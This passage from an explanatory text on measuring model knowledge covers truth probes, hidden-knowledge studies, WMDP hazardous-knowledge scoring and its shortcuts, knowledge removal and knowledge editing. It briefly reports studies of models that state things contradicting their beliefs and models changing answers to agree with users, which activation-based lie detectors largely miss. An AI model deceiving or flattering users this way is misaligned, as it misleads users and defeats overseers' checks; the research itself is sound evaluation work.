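The dot product multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w and leaves the language model unchanged. Here is an example with three activations instead of 4,096, invented values, and w = (2, −1, 0.5):

| Statement | h − μ | w · (h − μ) | p(true) |
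|---|---|---|---|
| The maker of the Volvo B58 is Volvo Buses | (0.8, −0.4, 0.6) | 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 0.91 |
| The maker of the Volvo B58 is BMW | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −1.2 | 0.23 |

This probe correctly separates the two statements. The result is evidence about the language model only if the probe's training statements did not mention the B58, because otherwise the probe could have learned the fact from them. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out facts. They often report the AUC, which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

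*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified new statements with 94 per cent accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B.

### What a probe may have learned instead

A flexible enough probe can learn a task without much help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "the" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. They define

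selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second result is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the extra layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy.

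*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents selectivity as a check on probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation.

Control tasks are less useful when a probe is tested on held-out facts. If every vehicle were assigned a random maker, even a very flexible probe would score at chance on vehicles outside its training set. Holding out facts already prevents memorising them, but the probe can still learn a more general cue, for example that a sentence containing "Volvo" twice is usually true.

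Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests for such cues by training classifiers on the text alone, using short runs of letters and words. These classifiers were right 97 to 99 per cent of the time on statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", so a probe with a similar score shows little about the model. But the classifiers' accuracy fell to 49 per cent when they were trained on number statements and tested on Spanish translations. Published probes reached 97 per cent in that test, so text cues don't explain the probes' result.

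Another model's activations can also serve as a baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on a different model's activations mostly did about as well as probes on the model's own, probably because models tend to find the same questions hard. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own activations did about 5 per cent better for factual questions and no better for maths. So activations contain some information about a model's own recall, but much less than a probe's overall score suggests.

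The most relevant confusion for this topic is between true and probable text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the truth of statements with the log-probability Llama 2 70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for statements like "The city of Paris is in France" but −0.63 for versions with "not", because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on statements without "not" could therefore score well by detecting how probable the text is, which loss already measures.

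Something similar happens in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, and from layer 4 on, the probes classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes mistook nearly all true negated statements for false ones and false for true, with an AUC close to 0. In the middle layers, they handled both affirmative and negated statements. A probe that accepts "The maker of the Volvo B58 is Volvo Buses" should therefore also accept "The maker of the Volvo B58 is not BMW".

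### Whether truth probes work on new kinds of statement

A stricter test holds out a whole relation, for example by training a probe on statements about capitals and authors and testing it on statements about manufacturers. A probe that passes can't be relying on patterns found only in statements about manufacturers.

Recent tests of this kind have had mixed results. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they did little better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the material worked on all of it, so the model has a shared signal for truth, but a probe trained on one kind of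 statement may not find it.

Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements also fail on more complex ones. A probe trained on whether exactly two of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on the same kind of statement about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those statements were true. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also changed which activations the probes relied on, and the weights of probes trained with and without this question were almost unrelated.

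The probes could have caused these failures. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the models' activations more directly by training a new probe for each way of altering the statements. They added typos, changed the word order, or translated the statements into French or Spanish. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but the AUC fell as the alterations raised the statements' perplexity. The same happened when they asked the model whether each statement was true.

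Haller and colleagues show that a probe can miss a fact because of how the researcher wrote the statement, just as a question can miss one because of how it is written. They also conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to the training text. That seems too strong, since typos can remove information that any reader would need, and a model may understand a translation less well.

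A model's beliefs can also differ from the truth. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold beliefs that contradict what they say. Cooney first confirmed those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that use activations worked on models told to lie but did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

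### Changing the activations and watching the output

A probe may find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced the activations at one layer and token with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE". The effect was large at the city's name, at the end of the statement and at the end of the prompt. They think the activations at the end of the statement store the model's judgement of whether it is true. By changing activations there, they could make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

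The same experiment on the bus would copy activations from "The maker of the Volvo B58 is Volvo Buses" into the statement about BMW. If the model then answered "TRUE", that would show it uses those activations to judge the statement. It still wouldn't show that the model uses them when someone asks it to name the maker.

Researchers can also remove the information that a probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for grammatical properties such as parts of speech and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the information. But it is difficult to remove only the target information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that with the original method, removing random information hurt the model more than removing the target information in two cases out of three. Two newer methods did not have this problem.

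The activations that best reveal truth may not be the ones that help a model answer. Ying and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions, subtracting the log-probability of a wrong answer from that of the right answer of the same type. Shifting the activations along directions specific to one kind of truth increased this difference by an average of 0.05, while shifting them along the direction that worked for all kinds reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, since 0.05 changes the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5 per cent, but they are a reason not to assume that a successful probe has found what the model uses for recall.

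### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman and colleagues used probes to test whether models know more facts than they express. They define knowledge as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. For a question and a way of scoring answers,

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K is 1 if every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. Their full definition averages K over all wordings of the question, but they used only one wording to save computation.

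They compare external scores, which use only the model's token probabilities, with an internal score from a linear probe. There are three external scores: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probe reads the model's activations for the question and answer together. These are Gemma's scores for the Volvo B58:

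| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

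K measures only the order of the scores, so Gemma counts as knowing the fact perfectly by the probe's ranking. But the probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so it would reject all six answers if used as a true-or-false classifier. The bus's name contains "Volvo", so the probe might have ranked the two Volvo answers first without any information about this particular bus.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every model and type of question. On average, K was 40 per cent higher with the probe than with the best external score, but the difference was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama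 3 8B.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it. The model's loss on these correct answers was very high. In most cases it gave them a probability below 0.01, which is a loss of more than 4.6 nats.

The probe's correct training examples were built from the model's most likely token at each step, and its incorrect examples were sampled more randomly. The probe is unlikely to have learned only this difference, because it would then favour likely answers like "BMW" over answers that the model never gives. But ranking an answer that a researcher supplies is recognition, which is easier than recall. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. If the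 missing correct answers had been added to the samples, accuracy would have been 32.0 per cent.

### Whether hidden knowledge is really hidden

Calderon and colleagues suggest that facts that seem accessible only through a model's activations may be encoded facts that the model can recall in the right context. On this view, Gemma might name Volvo Buses if the question came after a passage about Volvo's buses. Gekhman and colleagues didn't try this, so their results can't rule it out.

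Calderon and colleagues found some evidence, without using a probe, that models can recognise answers they fail to produce. Reversing a question usually reduced recall, but in multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment also suggests that Llama 3 8B can recognise such answers, because asking it whether an answer was correct revealed most of what the probe found.

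Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make a related argument in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations had an AUC of 0.964, but much of the information it used was also available in the model's output probabilities. The difference between the log-probabilities for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.887. "YES" was always more probable, but the difference tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger difference before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the log-probabilities.

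This explains less of Gekhman and colleagues' result than it might seem to, because K depends only on how the answers to a question are ranked. A general preference for "True" raises all their scores and doesn't change the ranking. The experiment also tested logic, not stored facts. It does show that researchers should compare a probe with the model's own probabilities, as Gekhman and colleagues did, before they call knowledge hidden.

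Most likely, models hold some information about facts that they almost never state, but a probe is often not the only way to reach it. No one knows how much of the remaining gap better prompts would close.

### Comparing the five kinds of test

The table applies each kind of test to the maker of the Volvo B58.

| Test | What success shows | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Access needed | Cost |
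|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on "Volvo Buses" | The model expects this answer in this text | It copies "Volvo" from the bus's name | It prefers another correct answer, such as "Volvo" | Token probabilities | One run per text |
| Cloze test | The right maker is more probable than the others | The right maker is the most common one | The sentence suits a different kind of word | Token probabilities | Up to one run per candidate |
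| Paraphrase tests | Recall holds across the wordings tried | It makes the same guess every time | One question is badly worded | Answers only | Several answers per wording |
| Elicitation | The model can give the answer with help | The help teaches the answer, or one of many guesses is right | Nobody tries the right prompt | Answers, or parameters for fine-tuning | From a few prompts to a training run |
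| Probe | Activations separate the right maker from wrong ones | It detects a cue, such as a repeated "Volvo" | It reads the wrong layer, or the information isn't linear | Internal activations | Labelled examples and a little training |

For most commercial models, outsiders can use only paraphrase tests and the simpler kinds of elicitation. Calderon and colleagues put the cost of their full set of tests at about $500 for a leading model, or roughly 23 cents per fact. A linear probe takes little compute to train and run, but checking it against the model's answers can take a lot. Gekhman and colleagues needed 1,000 answers to each question and a grade for each distinct answer, so they tested only fairly small models.

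Some disagreements between the tests are easier to interpret than others. If a model has low loss on a fact that it could not have guessed or copied, but a probe can't distinguish true statements about that fact from false ones, the probe has probably failed. The model calculates its token probabilities from the activations in its last layer, so those activations must have contained the information when it predicted the answer.

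The opposite case, high loss with a successful probe, is harder to interpret. If the probe has passed the checks for cues, the model has some information that favours the right answer, and high loss is not evidence that the fact is absent. But Gemma still gives BMW as the maker of the bus, and under Calderon and colleagues' definition it doesn't know the fact until it can answer correctly when asked.

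## Loss and likelihood in tests of hazardous knowledge

Developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, so they test models for knowledge of these subjects. Some also try to keep the knowledge out of a model or remove it. A low score on such a test, or a high loss on texts about the subject, is reassuring. But anyone who concludes from such a result that the model is safe is relying on premise 4, that high loss means the knowledge is absent.

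### How a multiple-choice score comes from probabilities

The best-known public test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that academics and consultants wrote its questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing dangerous questions would itself be a risk, so the test covers knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind or a step towards it. An early version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

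Each question has four options. The prompt contains the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model doesn't have to write anything. Researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the four letters and take the most probable one as its answer:

answer = the letter ℓ with the highest ln p(ℓ | question and options)

This amounts to comparing the model's loss on four possible next tokens. Only the ranking of these losses matters, so a model can get a question right despite a high loss on the correct letter. The prompt also contains the right answer, so the test measures recognition rather than recall.

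Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They add that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

To check that WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, its developers used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models had similar accuracy on the public and private questions, before and after the developers applied a method for removing knowledge. This is good evidence that the public questions track more sensitive knowledge. But the private questions came from the same writing process, so they probably share any quirks that make the public ones easy to guess. They also test only knowledge, so they can't show that a model with a lower score is less able to help with an attack.

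Developers still score WMDP this way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Beam got 62.4 per cent of the chemistry questions right, and the models in the comparison ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent. Reflection used this result, among others, to rate Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", which means Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open models.

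The score may understate what Beam knows. Beam can reason before it answers, but this method uses the probabilities immediately after "Answer:", before any reasoning. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning helped such models recall facts, though it may help less when the question already lists the right answer. Comparing models is safer than relying on a single score, as long as reasoning would help them all about equally.

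### Choosing the right option without the question

WMDP scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. This is probably because true answers often need extra detail to be precise. Like the shortcuts in next-token prediction, this rule can give right answers without knowledge of the relevant facts.

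They then showed three models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.7 per cent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 per cent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 per cent. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179, so many of the same questions must have been easy for all three.

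O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside and used the other 868 as a stricter test. They applied it to models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch. One model trained on ordinary text. For the others, they first removed documents containing specialist terms from biology papers related to WMDP. The strong filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in that stage but kept more documents in the final one. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

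| Training text | All 1,273 questions | The 405 set aside | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

How much the unfiltered model knows depends on how well it guesses. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g. Then

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

If the model guesses at random, g is 0.25 and its score of 52.8 per cent means that it knows 37 per cent of the answers. If it always guesses the longest option and is right 46 per cent of the time, the same score means that it knows only 13 per cent. Nobody knows how often the model used this cue, so its score is compatible with quite different amounts of knowledge.

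However, a model that picks the right option without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut, because some options are complete statements and a model that knows biology could recognise the true one. Filtering lowered accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points on the 405 questions, but by only about 9 on the other 868. Picking the longest option requires no knowledge of biology, so at least some of the success on the 405 questions must have come from something the models learned from the removed documents.

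The stricter test doesn't eliminate guessing either. Subtracting the 405 questions from Llama 3.3 70B's total shows that it got about 34 per cent of the remaining 868 right without seeing the questions. The filtered models did about as well when given the questions. They are ten times smaller and may be worse at picking up cues, but their scores could still be above chance without any of the knowledge that WMDP is meant to measure.

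### Comparing the losses of the four answers

O'Brien and colleagues also turned the questions into a cloze test, in which the model never sees the list of options. They give it the question followed by one of the four answers, calculate the probability of that answer, and repeat this for the other three. For an answer a of n tokens, the score is

score(a) = (1/n) · Σ ln p(aₜ | question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

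Each answer's score is its average loss per token with the sign reversed, so the test picks the answer with the lowest average loss. Without dividing by length, the test would almost never pick a long answer, because every extra token adds to the total loss. The researchers left out 197 questions that make sense only when the options are shown, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option, leaving 1,076.

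On this test, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the filtered models scored about 25 per cent, which is chance. Yet the filtered models had scored 9 to 10 percentage points above chance on the stricter multiple-choice test. This is probably because a model reads each answer alone on this test but sees all four together on the multiple-choice test, where it can use cues that depend on comparing them, such as which answer is longest or most carefully worded.

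Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain why the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about 2 percentage points, so the gap between them barely changed.

A harder objection is that the cloze test may simply be less sensitive. If so, the filtered models could still have some knowledge that multiple choice reveals and the cloze test misses. All the models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did much worse on the cloze test, including widely used ones that should know more biology than theirs. These are some of the results, in per cent:

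| Model | All multiple-choice questions | The stricter 868 | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Gemma is 9 points ahead of the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice test but level with it on the cloze test. Llama scores higher than Tulu on multiple choice but lower on the cloze test. At least one of the two formats must therefore measure something besides knowledge of biology.

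The cloze test compares answers by their average loss, so tokens that have little to do with the fact can decide the result. Even a model trained on the relevant papers gets only 36 per cent, so a score at chance is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues have better evidence from two other experiments. In the first, they wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The models could therefore understand such questions and use the information once they had it. In the second, the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Scores rose much more slowly than in models where other researchers' methods had suppressed the knowledge after training, as one would expect if the filtered models had never learned the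 facts.

A score above chance doesn't prove that the filter failed, either. The list of specialist terms came from a collection of papers that Li and colleagues supply with WMDP, and some questions may depend on knowledge from elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026) tests this by searching the collection for each subject for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one of these words appeared for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. Many of the matches were coincidental, so the real overlap is smaller. A model could therefore lose all the knowledge in these collections and still answer a fair number of the questions.

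### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues expected that teaching a model falsehoods about dangerous biology would leave it even less knowledgeable than filtering alone would. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection of biology papers in two ways. In the first version, it replaced names, numbers and technical terms with plausible but wrong ones. In the second, it replaced the information about dangerous biology with mangled school-level facts about cells. The researchers then mixed these documents into the last stage of training.

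The false documents made the filtered models slightly slower to learn real biology later, at least on multiple-choice questions. But on most of the other tests, the documents were more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. For instance, a model trained on biology vocabulary may be better at identifying which option sounds like it came from a paper.

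Another possibility is that the documents still contained some truth. Claude was told to leave common knowledge unchanged in the first version and to keep the main subject of each paragraph in the second. O'Brien and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations. If theirs is right, a model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test can rise even though the model has learned nothing true about the subject. A developer who saw only the score would think the model had become more dangerous.

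### Measuring removed biology by its loss

Very small models score near chance on multiple-choice tests whatever they were trained on, so Shilov and colleagues used loss on text to measure how much biology knowledge they had removed from a model with 254 million parameters. They trained the model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7 per cent of the tokens.

The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology. When the model trained on a biology article, only the reserved part changed. After training, they set that part to zero, which should delete most of what the model learned from those articles. They compared the resulting model with two others trained on filtered text. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

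Setting parameters to zero can make certain words extremely improbable in every context. The loss on biology would then be very high even if the model could still tell which biological term belongs in which sentence. Han and colleagues found a related effect in models trained on Korean. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues calibrate every model before measuring its loss. They add a constant b to the model's score for each token v in the vocabulary, which changes the probabilities to

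p′(v | context) ∝ p(v | context) · exp(b(v))

The correction uses 50,257 constants, one for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers choose them to minimise the loss on biology plus 100 times the loss on everything else, so that the correction can't lower the loss on biology by raising it on other subjects.

Suppose the model gives "enzyme" a probability of 0.0001 wherever the word should appear, which is a loss of 9.2 nats. Adding a constant of 4.6 to its logit multiplies the odds by about 100, so the probability rises to 0.01 and the loss falls to 4.6 nats. Because the constant is the same in every context, it can correct how common "enzyme" is overall, but it can't help the model distinguish sentences that need "enzyme" from those that need "hormone". If the loss is still high after calibration, the remaining loss therefore has some cause other than uniform suppression of certain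 words. It could still come from suppression that depends on the context, for example if the right term becomes improbable only in sentences about biology.

The average loss could also be high because a few biology tokens had enormous losses while most were as easy to predict as before. The average would then greatly overstate how much knowledge had been removed. Shilov and colleagues checked for this by plotting the losses of individual tokens in the biology articles. Losses had risen moderately across many tokens, and the high average was not due to a small group of extreme values.

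This check rules out one kind of misleading average, but it treats all tokens alike. Most tokens on Wikipedia state no specific fact, so the plot mostly reflects tokens that don't test factual knowledge. A model that had become bad at the style and vocabulary of biology articles could produce a similar plot.

A difference in nats is hard to interpret, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more training than lowering it from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore translate loss into computing power. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes on all of Wikipedia and fitted a curve of the form

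loss = α · C^(−β)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. By solving for C, they could work out how much computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss as a model with its biology removed. The table shows how much less this is, in per cent, than the computation used to train the full ordinary model:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
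|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved parameters | 99 | 38 | 5 |
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |

After the removal, the model predicted biology text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the computation. On general subjects, it was only slightly worse than the full model. The filtered models did better than the full model on general subjects because the freed training time went to more text about them, which is why their numbers there are negative.

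The 99 per cent figure is an extrapolation. The smallest of the four ordinary models used about 1.8 per cent as much computation as the largest, so the researchers never measured a model at 1 per cent. The figure also comes from an average loss, so it doesn't show whether any particular fact is gone.

Retraining results support the claim that the removal was deep. The model with reserved parameters needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's loss on biology, as did the strictly filtered model. A model with its biology suppressed after training needed only 13 million. However, in a comparison that matched the models' general ability, the loss of the model with reserved parameters at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues think their method may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

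They also measured recovery by loss, and never asked the model a question about biology. They say that their models are too small for WMDP to give meaningful results. Their evidence shows that the model became much worse at predicting biology articles, but does not show how many biology questions the full model could have answered or how many it still could. Ordinary biology on Wikipedia is also only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which is rarer in training text and may be harder to label.

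### From knowledge to practical help

Even a perfect measure of knowledge wouldn't show how much a model can help someone do harm. Reflection attaches this caveat to Beam's chemistry score on WMDP. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could apply its knowledge throughout a task with several steps, so a higher score does not by itself show that the model could help make a weapon. Beam also scored 61 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where 31 per cent is enough to beat the median expert, but Reflection cautions that the test doesn't measure whether Beam would make anyone better at laboratory work.

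Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models. The researchers chose leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and provided them without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

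Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of a virology project. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The group with models succeeded more often at growing cells, one of the central tasks, by 68.8 per cent to 55.3 per cent. It also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

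Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results comes from skills that no text-based test covers, such as handling equipment and keeping samples sterile. But the models also made factual mistakes: they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials when a task required specific ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. These models date from mid-2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trial doesn't measure how much help a novice would get today.

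Reflection ran a smaller trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. They had five hours to write a plan for a difficult virology project, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3, another open model. The two models scored almost the same on the test about human pathogens, 61 and 60 per cent, but the plans scored an average of 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Most of this difference came from one person using Kimi K3, who scored 56. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. Beam also refuses dangerous biology requests much more often than Kimi K3, which could produce such a difference even if both models knew the same facts.

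## Does a raised probability show that an edit changed what the model knows?

Facts change, and retraining a large model after every change would be expensive. Knowledge editing is a cheaper alternative, in which a developer adjusts a model to change its answer about one fact while keeping its other answers. Researchers often test editing methods with false statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. A model is unlikely to answer "Paris" unless the edit had an effect.

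### What the usual scores measure

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, use three scores that are typical of the field. Write o for the old answer and o* for the new one:

efficacy = share of edits where P(o*) > P(o) in the edited sentence

paraphrase score = the same share in reworded sentences

neighbourhood score = share of sentences about similar subjects where P(o) > P(o*)

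After the edit, "Paris" should be a more probable completion than "Seattle" for "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and for other wordings of that sentence. "Seattle" should still be more probable in sentences about other Seattle landmarks.

Efficacy is a loss measurement on one sentence, because it asks which of two answers has the lower loss. Suppose an edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.03 and "Seattle" 0.02. Their losses are 3.51 and 3.91 nats, so the edit counts as a success, although the model will nearly always write something else. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a stricter version:

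rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises p from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.90, and the weak edit to "Paris" would score at most 0.03. But the score is still measured on the edited sentence, and most editing methods work by lowering the loss on that same sentence. A high score therefore mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

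When Meng and colleagues simply fine-tuned GPT-J on each new statement, efficacy was 100 per cent and the paraphrase score was 96.6, but the neighbourhood score fell from 83.0 to 10.3 because the model now gave the new answer for almost any similar subject.

A large rise in probability is still evidence that the model has encoded the new fact, since only the edit can explain the rise. It is less clear whether the model can use the new fact in other contexts, or whether the old fact is gone.

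### Locating a fact in order to edit it

Meng and colleagues developed their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), while trying to find out where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They ran the model three times on each prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer much less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the activations at one layer and token from the first run. If the right answer became probable again, those activations probably carried the fact.

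Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that such a layer works like a lookup table that takes in a pattern k for the subject and outputs a pattern v for its properties.

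ROME changes one entry in the table. It first averages the layer's activations for the subject's name over several contexts to get k*. Then it searches for an output v* that makes the new answer probable without changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, it replaces the layer's matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

C summarises the patterns that normally reach the layer, and Λ is chosen so that Ŵk* = v*. The edit produces the new output for the Space Needle while changing other entries as little as possible.

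If ROME works by overwriting a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

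ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain within any one layer. But the same lack of a relationship appeared with other models, editing methods and scores. An edit can evidently succeed far from where the old fact seems to be, so success doesn't show that the edit replaced the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that current editing methods may only be able to suppress knowledge, not modify it.

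### Facts that should change with the edit

If a model has really taken in a new fact, its answers to related questions should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test called RippleEdits to check this. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a false extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then answer as follows:

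| What the question tests | Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's new sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
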